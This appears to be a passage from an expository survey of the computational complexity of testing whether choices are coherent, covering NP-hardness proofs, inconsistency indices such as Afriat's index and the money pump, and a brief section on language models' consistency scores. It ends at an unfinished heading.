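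Other hidden structure is manageable. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (He and Hu, 2026) considers a person who fills in the same survey several times, each time under a different constraint on the combination of answers. She has an ideal set of answers that the researcher doesn't know. In each round, the ideal lies on one of two sides of the answers she gave, and the side determines which changes count as improvements. The test runs in polynomial time, even though $n$ rounds seem to give $2^n$ patterns of sides, each needing its own GARP test.

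Most of these patterns are impossible. If the survey has just one question, $n$ answers divide the scale into at most $n+1$ intervals, and every ideal within an interval gives the same pattern. He and Hu extended this idea to $m$ questions by arranging the recorded answers in a tree, which leaves at most $2(m+1)n$ patterns. For ten questions and thirty rounds, that is at most 660 patterns instead of about a billion. The whole test runs in polynomial time, although finding the largest set of rounds that are consistent with one another is still NP-hard.

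### Several preference orders in one person

One person's preferences can also vary with the context. *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior* (Demuynck, 2010) describes an example from Luce and Raiffa. A diner picks chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak tartare, but picks the steak tartare when the menu also includes frog's legs. Frog's legs are difficult to prepare, so he takes them as a sign that the chef can make good steak tartare. Explaining both choices takes two rankings of the dishes, one for restaurants that serve frog's legs and one for the rest.

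Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler proposed explaining choices with a collection of rankings, where each choice is the best option on the menu according to at least one ranking. Enough rankings can explain any set of choices, since we can put a different option at the top of each, so a collection is informative only if it is small. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) proved in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given number of rankings is enough to explain a set of choices.

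The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, which is dividing a network of people into as few groups of mutual friends as possible. Each person gets a menu containing that person, everyone who is not their friend, and a dummy option. The recorded choice from each menu is its owner. If Ann and Ben are not friends, each appears on the other's menu, so a ranking that fits both choices would have to put Ann above Ben and Ben above Ann. If they are friends, their choices don't conflict. One ranking can therefore explain a set of menus exactly when their owners are all friends with each other, so the smallest number of rankings equals the smallest number of groups.

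Demuynck showed that the problem is NP-complete for two rankings, even if every menu has only two or three options. With one ranking, it only requires searching for a cycle. Apesteguia and Ballester found that the problem is easier when the data include a single choice from every possible menu. Trying every collection of rankings then takes only slightly more than polynomial time in the size of the data, mainly because the data are so large. Fifteen options give more than 32,000 menus.

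In another model, by Manzini and Mariotti, people apply several criteria in a fixed order. In their example, an arbitrator first rejects any option that is Pareto inferior to another, meaning that switching would help someone and hurt nobody, and then picks the fairest of those that remain. Suppose C is Pareto superior to A, A is fairer than B, and B is fairer than C. He then chooses C over A, A over B, and B over C. His choices form a cycle even though he follows a simple procedure without error. Demuynck found that when each recorded choice is a single option, testing whether two criteria can explain the data takes polynomial time, but the problem is NP-complete for three or more.

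### Choices in games

When people's choices affect each other, an observer may want to know whether they are in Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing only her own action. Galambos (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, studies whether a record of past games is consistent with Nash equilibrium when the players' preferences are unknown. The record is consistent if some preferences would make the observed outcomes, and no others, the equilibria. This test assumes that we observe every outcome the players would have been willing to settle on.

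In his example, one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left, Middle or Right. They play four games, with some of the actions unavailable each time:

| Game | First player's options | Second player's options | Observed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up, Down | Left, Middle | Down, Left |
| 2 | Up, Down | Middle, Right | Up, Right |
| 3 | Up | Left, Middle | Up, Middle |
| 4 | Down | Middle, Right | Down, Middle |

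Game 3 shows that if the first player goes Up, the second player prefers Middle to Left. Game 4 shows that if the first player goes Down, the second player prefers Middle to Right. If the first player likes Up at least as much as Down when the second player chooses Middle, then Up and Middle is an equilibrium of game 1, but the players did not choose it. If he instead prefers Down when the second player chooses Middle, then Down and Middle is an equilibrium of game 2, which they also did not choose. So no preferences fit the record, even though the preferences revealed by the observed outcomes contain no cycle.

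The contradiction comes from outcomes that did not occur. If an outcome is not an equilibrium, at least one player would have preferred a different action, but the data do not show which player or which action. In a game with two players and three actions each, every missing outcome has four possible explanations, at least one of which must be true. These either-or conditions resemble the clauses of a 3-SAT problem, and Galambos proved by reduction from 3-SAT that the problem is NP-complete even with two players.

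More observations can make the problem easy. Galambos gives a polynomial-time test for records that include, for every outcome in every game, the smaller games in which one player chooses and the others' actions stay fixed. In the example, it would help to see the first player choose between Up and Down when the second player can only play Middle. Collecting more games of the original kind, however, may only add more either-or conditions.

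An individual buyer's choices are coherent exactly when they satisfy the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), a simple condition on chains of preferences. Galambos (2018), in *Descriptive Complexity and Revealed Preference Theory*, shows that Nash equilibrium has no analogous axiom. Testing whether choices are consistent with Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, but conditions that combine basic logic with such chains take only polynomial time to check, so none of them can characterise Nash equilibrium unless P = NP.

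A test that is intractable in general may still be easy on real records. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025) examines markets in which people swap houses. The test is whether some set of preferences would make the final allocation stable, meaning that no group could all do better by trading the houses they started with. The test is also NP-complete, but a computer completed it for every market in the study's data within seconds.

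### Options described by features

If flats are described by twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether they have a balcony, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible flats. Nobody can rank them all, so people might give rules, such as preferring a balcony if the flat is on an upper floor. A conditional preference network (CP-net) is a collection of such rules. Each rule gives the preferred value of one feature under some condition on the others, all else being equal. The rules must give exactly one preferred value for each feature under every combination of the other features.

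*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) compares whole options using improving flips. An improving flip changes one feature to its preferred value and leaves the others unchanged. One option dominates another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first. A CP-net is consistent (the field's usual word for coherent) if no option dominates itself.

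Suppose a diner chooses red or white wine and meat or fish. With red wine she prefers meat, and with white wine she prefers fish. With meat she prefers white wine, and with fish she prefers red. Starting from red wine and fish, she would switch to meat, then to white wine, then back to fish, and finally back to red wine. Each switch gives her a meal she prefers, but the four switches form a cycle, so her rules are inconsistent. Removing any one rule would break the cycle, so checking the rules in pairs would not reveal the inconsistency.

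Now suppose she prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. The cycle disappears. Both of these pairings dominate the two mixed dinners, but the rules don't determine which of these pairings she likes better.

In both cases, her preference about wine depends on the food and her preference about food depends on the wine. Preferences without such a circular dependence between features are always consistent, because we can list the features so that the preference about each one depends only on features earlier in the list. If there were a cycle of improving flips, one of the features that change would come first in the list. Everything its preferred value depends on would stay the same throughout the cycle, so it could flip to that value but never back, and the cycle could not return to its start.

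Checking for circular dependence is fast because it requires searching for a cycle only among the features, not among the options. A learner could therefore guarantee consistency by allowing only rules without circular dependence. But as Goldsmith and colleagues note, no such set of rules reproduces the preferences of the diner who matches her wine to her food.

For CP-nets in general, Goldsmith and colleagues proved that testing consistency is PSPACE-complete, and so is testing whether one given option dominates another. Their proof uses planning problems, which ask whether some sequence of the available actions leads from a starting state to a goal. They break the actions into steps that each change one feature, then turn each step into a preference for its result under the conditions that make the step possible. A plan is then a chain of improving flips, so the goal dominates the starting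 state exactly when a plan exists.

To extend this to consistency, the proof adds a counter that goes up with every action, so no state can occur twice. It then adds an action leading from the goal back to the start. Every cycle must use this action, so there is a cycle exactly when there is a plan.

A cycle in an ordinary preference graph is a short proof of incoherence, but the length of a cycle in a CP-net can grow exponentially with the number of features, so writing it down may be impractical. A program can still search for one with little memory, because it only has to keep track of a few options at a time.

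With twenty features, the full graph has about a million options and ten million arrows, and the linear-time test for cycles can process it in seconds. With forty features, it has about a trillion options and 22 trillion arrows. If the features have no circular dependence, the best option is easy to find at any size by going through the features in order and giving each its preferred value. A system that only needs to recommend one option may therefore never have to decide whether one option dominates another.

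### Beliefs about combinations of events

Expected utility requires a person choosing under uncertainty to have coherent beliefs about how likely different events are. Beliefs are coherent if a single probability distribution over all possible states of the world produces them.

Suppose someone has invited Ann, Ben and Carla. She thinks there is a 70% chance that exactly one of Ann and Ben will come, and the same chance for Ben and Carla and for Ann and Carla. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, but all three together are not. At least two of the guests must either both come or both stay away, so at most two of the three predictions can be true. Their probabilities can therefore add up to at most 2, but hers add up to 2.1.

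These beliefs also lead to bad bets. If she will pay 70 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar when exactly one of Ann and Ben comes, and the same for a ticket on each of the other two pairs, the three tickets cost her \$2.10 and return at most \$2. She loses at least ten cents whatever happens, and the size of such a guaranteed loss can measure how incoherent her beliefs are.

The general problem is probabilistic satisfiability. We have $m$ statements about $n$ events, each with a probability, and have to decide whether any distribution over the states gives every statement its probability. A state settles whether each event happens, so there are $2^n$ of them. If $p_s$ is the unknown probability of state $s$, and $\pi_i$ is the stated probability of statement $i$, the conditions are

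$$\sum_s p_s = 1, \qquad \sum_{s \,:\, i \text{ is true in } s} p_s = \pi_i \ \text{ for each } i, \qquad p_s \ge 0.$$

This is a linear program, but it has a column for every state. The three guests give eight columns and four equations, while fifty events give about $10^{15}$ columns, even if the person has made only a hundred judgments about them.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic satisfiability* (1988) that the problem is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as 3-SAT, which is a special case in which every statement has probability 1. The problem remains NP-complete when each statement requires only that at least one of two conditions hold, although that version is easy if every probability is 1.

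The problem is in NP because coherent beliefs always have a short proof. For $m$ judgments, if the linear program has a solution, it has one in which at most $m+1$ states have positive probability. Listing at most 101 states with their probabilities is therefore enough to prove that a hundred judgments are coherent. Solvers use this by starting with a few states and repeatedly looking for another that would bring the probabilities closer to the stated ones. Finding that state is NP-hard, but programs can often do it in practice. Proving incoherence is harder because it requires checking that a set of bets loses money in every state, which can take a long time even if the bets are short to write down.

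If the events are mutually exclusive, as when a person judges which of ten candidates will win an election, there are only ten states and the linear program is small. The number of states becomes a problem only when events can occur in any combination.

### Utility functions that are easy to maximise

Like the observer, the person making the choices may face a difficult computation. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) point out in *The complexity of the consumer problem* that finding the best affordable basket is NP-hard when goods come only in whole units. They consider it unlikely that a human could always do this, which seems to undermine any method that explains purchases as maximising a utility function.

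Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) proved in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* that if a finite set of purchases fits any utility function, it also fits one that is easy to maximise. Purchase data therefore can never show that a buyer's utility function is hard to maximise. In the 2010 working paper of the same name, "easy" refers to strongly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends on how many numbers the problem contains but not on their size.

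Afriat's theorem helps show why this is plausible for goods that people can buy in any quantity. The utility function it constructs is the minimum of several linear functions. To find the best basket within a budget, we can solve a linear program for the largest number that is no greater than any of these functions at some affordable basket.

The theorem answers the objection that purchases cannot come from utility maximisation because maximisation is too hard. It also means that a system learning from coherent purchases can learn a utility function that it can maximise. But the theorem only applies to purchases that fit some utility function, so it doesn't help to repair those that don't. It also doesn't make the tests for households, separability or games easier, because these require more than the existence of one utility function.

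The theorem also does not show that the easy function is the person's own. Many utility functions can fit the same purchases but give different rankings of baskets she has never had the chance to buy. If her true utility function is hard to maximise, replacing it with an easy one can lead to the wrong choice for a new budget.

Camara (2023), in *Tractable Choice*, considers choices from a rich set of menus rather than a finite record, and gets a very different result. He studies people who make many risky decisions at once, such as an investor choosing among thousands of shares. Camara proved that if she doesn't care which share a given amount of income comes from, maximising her expected utility is NP-hard unless her utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each share. An investor who is averse to risk in her total income does not have such a utility function.

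Another of his results assumes that NP-complete problems cannot be solved quickly even with advice prepared for each input size, which is somewhat stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Under this assumption, for many objectives, a person with limited computing time cannot both guarantee herself any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff and make choices that fit expected utility. If she gives up on fitting expected utility, fast algorithms can guarantee her at least half of the best payoff. Someone who pursues such an objective sensibly may therefore make choices that no expected utility function can explain.

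## Measuring how far data are from coherence

Most people fail an exact test of coherence if they make enough choices. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) tested 154 people who had each divided 50 budgets among three assets, and only 20 satisfied GARP. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) found violations in 396 of 494 households over 26 weeks of grocery shopping. A learner that accepted only coherent data would discard most of these people's choices, even if their contradictions involved little money. Economists have therefore proposed indices of how far a set of purchases is from satisfying GARP. One of the most popular takes seconds to compute on thousands of purchases, but several others are NP-hard to compute.

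### Five indices

The two purchases from the discussion of GARP show how the indices differ. A shopper buys (4,1) at prices (2,1) and (1,4) at prices (1,2). Each time she spends 9 when the other basket would have cost 6.

Afriat's index, also known as the critical cost efficiency index, shrinks all budgets by the same factor $e$ until the contradictions disappear. At factor $e$, basket $x^t$ counts as revealed preferred to $x^s$ only if

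$$p^t \cdot x^s \le e\; p^t \cdot x^t.$$

The index is the highest $e$ for which the remaining preferences satisfy GARP, or the limit of such values if there is no highest one. In the example both preferences stay strict until $e$ falls to 6/9, so the index is 2/3. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) credits Afriat with proving in 1973 that data satisfy GARP at factor $e$ exactly when there is a utility function under which the shopper never passed up a better basket that cost at most a fraction $e$ of her budget.

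Varian's index gives each purchase its own factor and keeps the factors as close to 1 as possible overall. Removing one of the two preferences is enough to break the cycle here, so one purchase keeps a factor of 1 and the other drops to just under 2/3. (At exactly 2/3, a weak preference would remain and still contradict the strict one.)

Houtman and Maks's index is the size of the largest coherent subset of the purchases, as a share of all the purchases. In the example it is 1/2, because the two purchases are incoherent together but either one is coherent alone.

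The money pump index, introduced by Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, is the share of her spending that a trader could extract from the shopper. On the first trip she could have taken the other basket and kept 3, so she was in effect willing to pay 3 to swap it for the one she chose. On the second trip she was willing to pay 3 for the opposite swap. A trader who sold her both swaps would collect 6 of the 18 she spent, which makes the index 1/3. For a cycle of purchases $k_1, \dots, k_m$ that returns to $k_1$, the formula is

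$$\frac{\sum_i p^{k_i} \cdot (x^{k_i} - x^{k_{i+1}})}{\sum_i p^{k_i} \cdot x^{k_i}}.$$

Most incoherent data contain several cycles, and Echenique and colleagues recommend taking the mean or median value across all the cycles. In one of Kader's examples, three purchases form three cycles with values of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2, so the mean is about 0.19.

Dean and Martin's minimum cost index is the lowest total cost of deleting arrows from the preference graph until no cycle remains, usually divided by total spending. *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test* (Shiozawa, 2015) defines the cost of deleting an arrow as the amount the buyer would have saved by taking the other basket. Deleting either arrow costs 3 in the example, so the index is 3/18, or 1/6.

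Coherent data score 1 on the first three indices and 0 on the last two. The indices respond very differently to additional data. Suppose the shopper makes 98 more purchases, also for 9 each, and none of them is part of a contradiction:

| Index | Two purchases | Same two among 100 | Exact computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat | 2/3 | 2/3 | Polynomial |
| Varian | just under 2/3, and 1 | just under 2/3 once, 1 for the rest | NP-hard |
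| Houtman and Maks | 1/2 | 99/100 | NP-hard |
| Money pump (mean) | 1/3 | 1/3 | NP-hard |
| Minimum cost | 1/6 | 1/300 | NP-hard |

Afriat's index depends only on the most serious contradictions, so one day of inconsistent purchases can determine a person's score, however consistently she shops afterwards. The mean money pump index doesn't improve either, because it averages over cycles and the later purchases add none. By contrast, someone with hundreds of tiny contradictions would have an Afriat index near 1 but a low Houtman–Maks index.

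Some of the indices can miss a violation of GARP when two baskets cost the same. Suppose a shopper buys (1,2) when both goods cost 1, and later buys (2,1) at prices (2,1). On the first trip the other basket would have cost the same, and on the second it would have saved her 1. These purchases violate GARP, but shrinking the budgets by any amount removes the first preference, so Afriat's index is 1, as if the data were coherent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out this flaw. The minimum cost index has it too, since removing the first preference costs nothing. The money pump index is positive whenever GARP fails, and here it is 1/8. However, it can jump: if the first basket had contained slightly less of either good, the shopper could not have afforded the other one that day, and the index would have dropped from 1/8 to 0.

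### Why some indices are hard to compute

As $e$ falls, the preference graph changes only when $e$ passes one of the ratios formed by dividing what another basket would have cost by what the person spent. In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues use this to compute Afriat's index exactly. Their algorithm sorts the ratios, runs the GARP test at the middle one, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. With 10,000 purchases there are nearly 100 million ratios, but the search needs only about 27 tests. With the fast GARP test of Talla Nobibon and colleagues, the computation takes about $n^2 \log n$ steps for $n$ purchases, or a few seconds for 10,000.

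For the indices of Varian and of Houtman and Maks, Cherchye and colleagues proved NP-hardness by translating the independent set problem, which asks for the largest group of people in a network such that no two of them are friends. Suppose Eve is friends with Dan and with Fay, but Dan and Fay are strangers. The translation creates one good and one shopping trip for each person. On each trip the shopper buys one unit of that person's own good at a price of 1, while the goods of the person's friends cost 0.1 and those of strangers cost 2:

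| Trip | Price of Dan's good | Price of Eve's good | Price of Fay's good | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan's | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | Dan's good |
| Eve's | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | Eve's good |
| Fay's | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | Fay's good |

On each person's trip, the shopper could have afforded the goods of that person's friends but not those of strangers. The trips of two friends therefore contradict each other, while the trips of two strangers have no arrow between them, so a set of trips is coherent exactly when it contains no two friends. Houtman and Maks's index keeps the trips of Dan and Fay, the largest group of strangers. Since the index picks out the largest group of strangers in any network, a fast algorithm for it would also solve the independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

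The argument for Varian's index needs one more step, because the index's factors can be fractions. Lowering Eve's factor from 1 to 0.5 removes none of her arrows, since her friends' goods cost only 0.1. The factor has to fall below 0.1 to remove them. Two friends whose factors are both 0.1 or more still contradict each other, so the people with factors of 0.1 or more must all be strangers to one another. If there are $n$ people and the low price is less than $1/n$, the remaining factors add up to less than 1. The factors can then total $k$ only if the network contains $k$ mutual strangers.

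This version of the index maximises the sum of the factors. Cherchye and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-hard if we instead minimise the sum of the reductions, each squared or raised to any fixed higher power. As the power grows without limit, only the largest reduction matters. The best choice is then to lower all factors equally, which gives Afriat's index and is easy to compute.

The translation also shows that Houtman and Maks's index is hard to approximate. It preserves sizes exactly, so an algorithm that always kept at least a tenth of the maximum number of purchases would also find a group of strangers, or independent set, at least a tenth the size of the largest. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the largest independent set, so none can guarantee a constant fraction for this index.

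Approximation results differ when we count the purchases removed instead of those kept. Boodaghians and Vetta, in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, show that with enough goods, minimizing the number removed is equivalent to deleting the fewest points from a graph so that no cycle remains. Paul Seymour found a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem with an approximation ratio that grows only about as fast as $\log n \log\log n$. Boodaghians and Vetta note that, under the Unique Games Conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant ratio unless P = NP. The two ways of counting differ most when the data are very incoherent. If at most 10 of 1,000 purchases can be kept, discarding all 1,000 removes only about 1% more than necessary but keeps none of those 10.

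The mean and median of the money pump index are hard to compute, as Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on the original proposal. Even 25 purchases have about 1.2 trillion potential cycles of length ten. The largest and smallest values, however, can be computed in polynomial time. To check whether any cycle has an index above 10%, for example, we take the amount the buyer could have saved at each arrow and subtract 10% of what she spent on that trip. A cycle has an index above 10% exactly when the numbers on its arrows add up to more than zero, and standard algorithms quickly find any such cycle. Repeating this with other percentages narrows down the maximum.

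Kader estimates the mean by sampling random orders of the purchases. For each order, a computer takes every run of consecutive purchases and joins its ends to make a cycle. It also treats each pair of non-adjacent purchases as a cycle. An order of $n$ purchases gives $(n-1)^2$ cycles, which the computer can evaluate in about $n^2$ steps. Short cycles appear in more orders than long ones, so they are given less weight. The estimate converges to the true mean as the number of orders grows. Data whose only contradictions are very long cycles could require an impractical number of orders, so the method is consistent with the hardness result. For most of the 396 incoherent households, 1,200 orders were enough.

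The minimum cost index is NP-hard by a similar construction. Shiozawa starts from any graph and creates one good and one shopping trip for each of its points. On each trip, the shopper buys one unit of that trip's own good at a price of 2. Every other good costs 1 if the graph has an arrow from the trip's point to that good's point, and 3 if it doesn't. Each arrow then costs exactly 1 to delete, so the index, before dividing by total spending, equals the smallest number of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. Finding this number, the size of the smallest feedback arc set, is NP-hard. Approximation algorithms for feedback arc sets can also be used to approximate the index.

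### Two goods or three

The constructions above use as many goods as trips, while many experiments offer only two goods. Boodaghians and Vetta showed that if no two baskets are the same and there are no ties, finding the fewest purchases to remove takes polynomial time with two goods and is NP-complete with three.

With two goods, any data that violate GARP contain two purchases that directly contradict each other, so removing at least one purchase from every such pair makes the data consistent. If we treat purchases as points and link each contradictory pair, the task is to find the smallest set of points that touches every link. This is NP-hard for arbitrary networks, but the networks that arise from two goods belong to a class called perfect graphs, for which Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver found a polynomial-time algorithm.

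A network is perfect if it contains neither of two patterns. One is a ring with an odd number of points, at least five, and no links except those around the ring. The other is the same ring with every linked pair unlinked and every unlinked pair linked. The first pattern cannot occur here. When two baskets contradict each other, one has more of the first good and the other has more of the second. Suppose basket B contradicts both A and C, but A and C do not contradict each other. If B lay between them and below the straight line from A to C, no budget line through B could make both of them affordable. If B lay between them on or above that line, A and C would contradict each other. So B has either more of the first good than both its neighbours or less than both. Baskets of these two types must alternate around the ring, which requires an even number of baskets. Boodaghians and Vetta exclude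 the second pattern with a similar argument.

With three goods, three purchases can form a cycle even though no two of them contradict each other, as in the earlier example that satisfied WARP. The geometry is also more complex. If all the baskets lie on a curved surface that bulges towards the origin, a budget plane through one basket cuts off a round cap containing the baskets the person could have afforded. With two goods, the surface is only a curve and the cap is a stretch of it. Boodaghians and Vetta prove that any arrangement of points and discs in the plane, with each point on the edge of its own disc, corresponds to purchases of three goods. An arrow runs from one point to another if the second lies in the first one's disc. They use such arrangements to encode a version of 3-SAT that remains NP-complete even though its puzzles can be drawn without crossing lines.

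### Exact answers on real data

The NP-hard indices can often be computed for data sets of the size that experiments produce. In one experiment, 93 people each divided 50 budgets between two accounts. The researchers' own program could not compute the Houtman–Maks index for six of them. If at most 41 of a person's 50 choices are coherent together, trying every larger set takes over 655 million checks. Dean and Martin (2009), in *How Consistent are your Choice Data?*, instead listed the cycles that contain no smaller cycle and looked for the smallest set of choices that includes at least one from each. This is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard, but good software exists for it. Their method solved all six cases exactly, taking at most 0.12 seconds for each. The largest coherent sets contained between 35 and 45 of the 50 choices. For one person, the original program had shown only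 that at least 31 choices were coherent, and the true number was 43.

Budgets with two goods are on the computationally easy side of Boodaghians and Vetta's threshold, so the difficulty with these six people came from the program used, not from the problem itself. Researchers nevertheless continued to report bounds. Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, quotes a 2014 study by Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman that gave only upper bounds for a few participants because the computation was so demanding.

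The newest exact method comes from *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, 2026), which proves that testing coherence does not require the multipliers $\lambda$ in Afriat's inequalities. The purchases are coherent exactly when each can be given a level between 0 and 1 so that the level falls by at least $1/(n+1)$ along every strict preference and does not rise along a weak one. The new program has one level and one yes-or-no variable, keep or remove, for each purchase. The best previous program also had a yes-or-no variable for every pair, or about a million for 1,000 purchases.

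He and Hu tested both programs on simulated shoppers who follow a utility function with some random noise. With 1,000 purchases, the new program solved every case in an average of about three minutes, while the old one always hit the one-hour limit. Data from shoppers who chose completely at random were harder to solve. With two goods the new program still solved every case, but with five goods and 500 or more purchases it never finished within an hour. Real data are usually closer to those of the noisy shoppers than to those of the random ones.

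Exact solvers can also make rounding errors. In one case, the older program reported a proven optimum of 487 coherent purchases out of 500, but the set it returned violated GARP, and the true maximum was 486. An ordinary GARP test on the purchases a solver keeps catches such mistakes and takes almost no time.

### Scores of people and language models

The 154 people who chose among three assets had an average Afriat index of 0.870. To make a typical participant's choices coherent, we would have to ignore her preference for what she bought over any basket that cost more than about 87% of what she spent. Even so, the assumption of coherence helped predict participants' later choices. Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model on artificial buyers who satisfy GARP, which reduced its prediction error for the real participants by 31% one choice ahead and by 17–18% over longer horizons.

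Kader estimated that the mean money pump index averaged about 6% of spending among the incoherent grocery shoppers. Echenique and colleagues had used the same data but counted only cycles of up to four purchases, which gives nearly the same average (6.10% instead of 6.07%). The most profitable single cycle averaged 9.4%. A few households were far less coherent, with a mean index as high as 28%.

Scores from different studies are risky to compare because they depend on the amount of data. In He and Hu's simulations with two goods, a shopper with a fixed amount of noise had an average Houtman–Maks index of 0.95 over 200 purchases, 0.89 over 500 and 0.83 over 1,000, because more purchases gave her more chances to contradict herself. The index for random shoppers fell from 0.52 to 0.38 over the same range. Aguiar and Kashaev cite similar evidence that Afriat's index is highly sensitive to the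 design of the experiment. A score therefore needs a benchmark, such as the score of random shoppers facing the same budgets.

The best-known scores for language models are very high. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average Afriat index was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than the average for people in a parallel experiment. Andrews points out that each task had only two goods and relatively few budgets. He suggests much richer tests, since models can answer thousands of questions cheaply.

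Other tests found less consistency. Andrews describes a 2025 study in which giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made it substantially less likely to satisfy GARP. The software project PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* tests choices from menus instead of budgets. In one scenario, a customer reports repeated outages, and the model can file a bug ticket or pass the case to an account manager. Adding an automatic reply to the menu should not change its choice between the original two, but such additions sometimes did. With randomness turned off, the model's choices satisfied SARP in 74% to 92% of scenarios, depending on the domain. PrefGraph tested GPT-4o-mini, which, like GPT-3.5, is now several generations old.

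Newer models are probably more consistent. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, cites research in which smaller and older models had less consistent preferences. Andrews cites a 2026 study that found widespread violations of expected utility, but many fewer in models that reasoned longer before answering. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. A score near 1 on one set of budgets is therefore weak evidence about how the same model would choose in another role or on another subject.

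### Choosing an index

Afriat's index is the obvious choice for screening large numbers of people or models because it can be computed quickly and exactly. It also changes continuously with the choices, so Andrews proposes using its distance from 1 as a penalty when training language models. The penalty can miss a violation when there are ties, but he proves that this almost never happens if the prices are drawn at random from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget. Aguiar and Kashaev caution that someone has to decide how heavily to weight the penalty, and that it could interfere with training in unexpected ways. The index depends on the worst contradictions, so a developer who also wants to know how common contradictions are needs a second measure.

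The money pump index is more suitable when the concern is that somebody might exploit the contradictions. The maximum is then more relevant than the mean, because a trader would look for the most profitable cycle. It is also easier to compute. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) connects a related quantity, the total money pump, to the person's own losses. If her utility is the value of her goods plus the money she has left, the total money pump is the least utility she can have wasted, given her purchases. The minimum cost index instead measures how much money is involved in the preferences that a learner would have to ignore.

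Ratings of chatbot answers don't involve prices, so the indices based on money do not apply to them. Houtman and Maks's index still applies if each comparison is counted as one observation, and it then equals the share of comparisons left after a minimum repair.

It is also the natural index for finding records to check by hand, since it comes with a list of observations whose removal makes the rest coherent. Varian's index adds a measure of how far each budget would have to shrink, which helps separate near-ties from serious contradictions. But several lists can be equally short. For the shopper with two purchases, removing either one gives the same score, so the index provides no reason to keep the basket she likes better.

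## Deciding whether a violation is an error

The indices measure how far a person's choices conflict, but not why. Suppose a rater prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. She may have misread a question, and reversing that judgment would then recover what she thinks. She may have judged the three pairs with different purposes in mind. She may have had no view about one pair and ticked a box because the form required it. Or her preferences may really be cyclic, and she would give the same judgments again tomorrow. A repair would make the same change in all four cases, although only a misreading is clearly a mistake.

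### Four sources of contradictions

A researcher who can go back to the rater can often tell these cases apart:

| Source | What to try | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Ask the same question again | The answer changes, and the cycle rarely returns |
| Context | Change the wording or the occasion | The answer changes with the circumstances and is stable within them |
| No preference | Improve one option slightly | The choice remains a toss-up |
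| Stable cycle | All of the above | The same cycle keeps returning |

Researchers can estimate how often people slip by repeating questions. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, assumes that a person's preference stays fixed while she answers the same question twice, and that she slips independently with probability $e$ each time. Her two answers then differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. If she reverses herself 18% of the time, $e$ is 10%. As calculated earlier, a rater with that slip rate produces a cycle in 9% of groups of three answers. The same cycle would appear twice in a row in fewer than 1% of groups, so a cycle that keeps recurring needs another explanation.

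If nobody records the context of choices, its effects can look just like slips. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), give the example of Jim, a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and always picks the closer place. She has a coherent ranking every day, and the cycle appears only when Jim combines the days, just as a Condorcet cycle appears when we combine voters' rankings. If Jim repeated a question on random days, her answers would differ 44% of the time, and Birnbaum's formula would give her a slip rate of one third. Jim has to record the day of the week to find out that she never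 slipped.

The form of the question is also part of the context. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews experiments in which people often choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Suppose someone picks gamble A over gamble B, but says A is worth \$4 to her and B \$5. If we take her answers at face value, she prefers B to \$4.50, \$4.50 to A, and A to B. Either her preferences contain a cycle or they depend on whether we ask for a choice or a price. Offering her direct choices between each gamble and \$4.50 would help show which.

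Sometimes a person has no preference to report. Two options are incomparable, or incommensurable, if neither is better and they are not equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Sartre's example of a student who has to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. The small-improvement test separates incomparable options from ties. If the student's two options were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better option. But he might be just as torn if the army offered him a slightly more useful post.

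Forcing people to choose between incomparable options can create cycles. The student prefers the better post to the ordinary one. If a questionnaire makes him compare each post with staying at home, and he tosses a coin both times, there is a one in four chance that he will choose the ordinary post over home and home over the better post. Together with his preference for the better post, these answers form a cycle, even though he hasn't misjudged anything. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend letting people say that they are indifferent, which most experiments on cycles have not done.

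### How many cycles survive a model of noise

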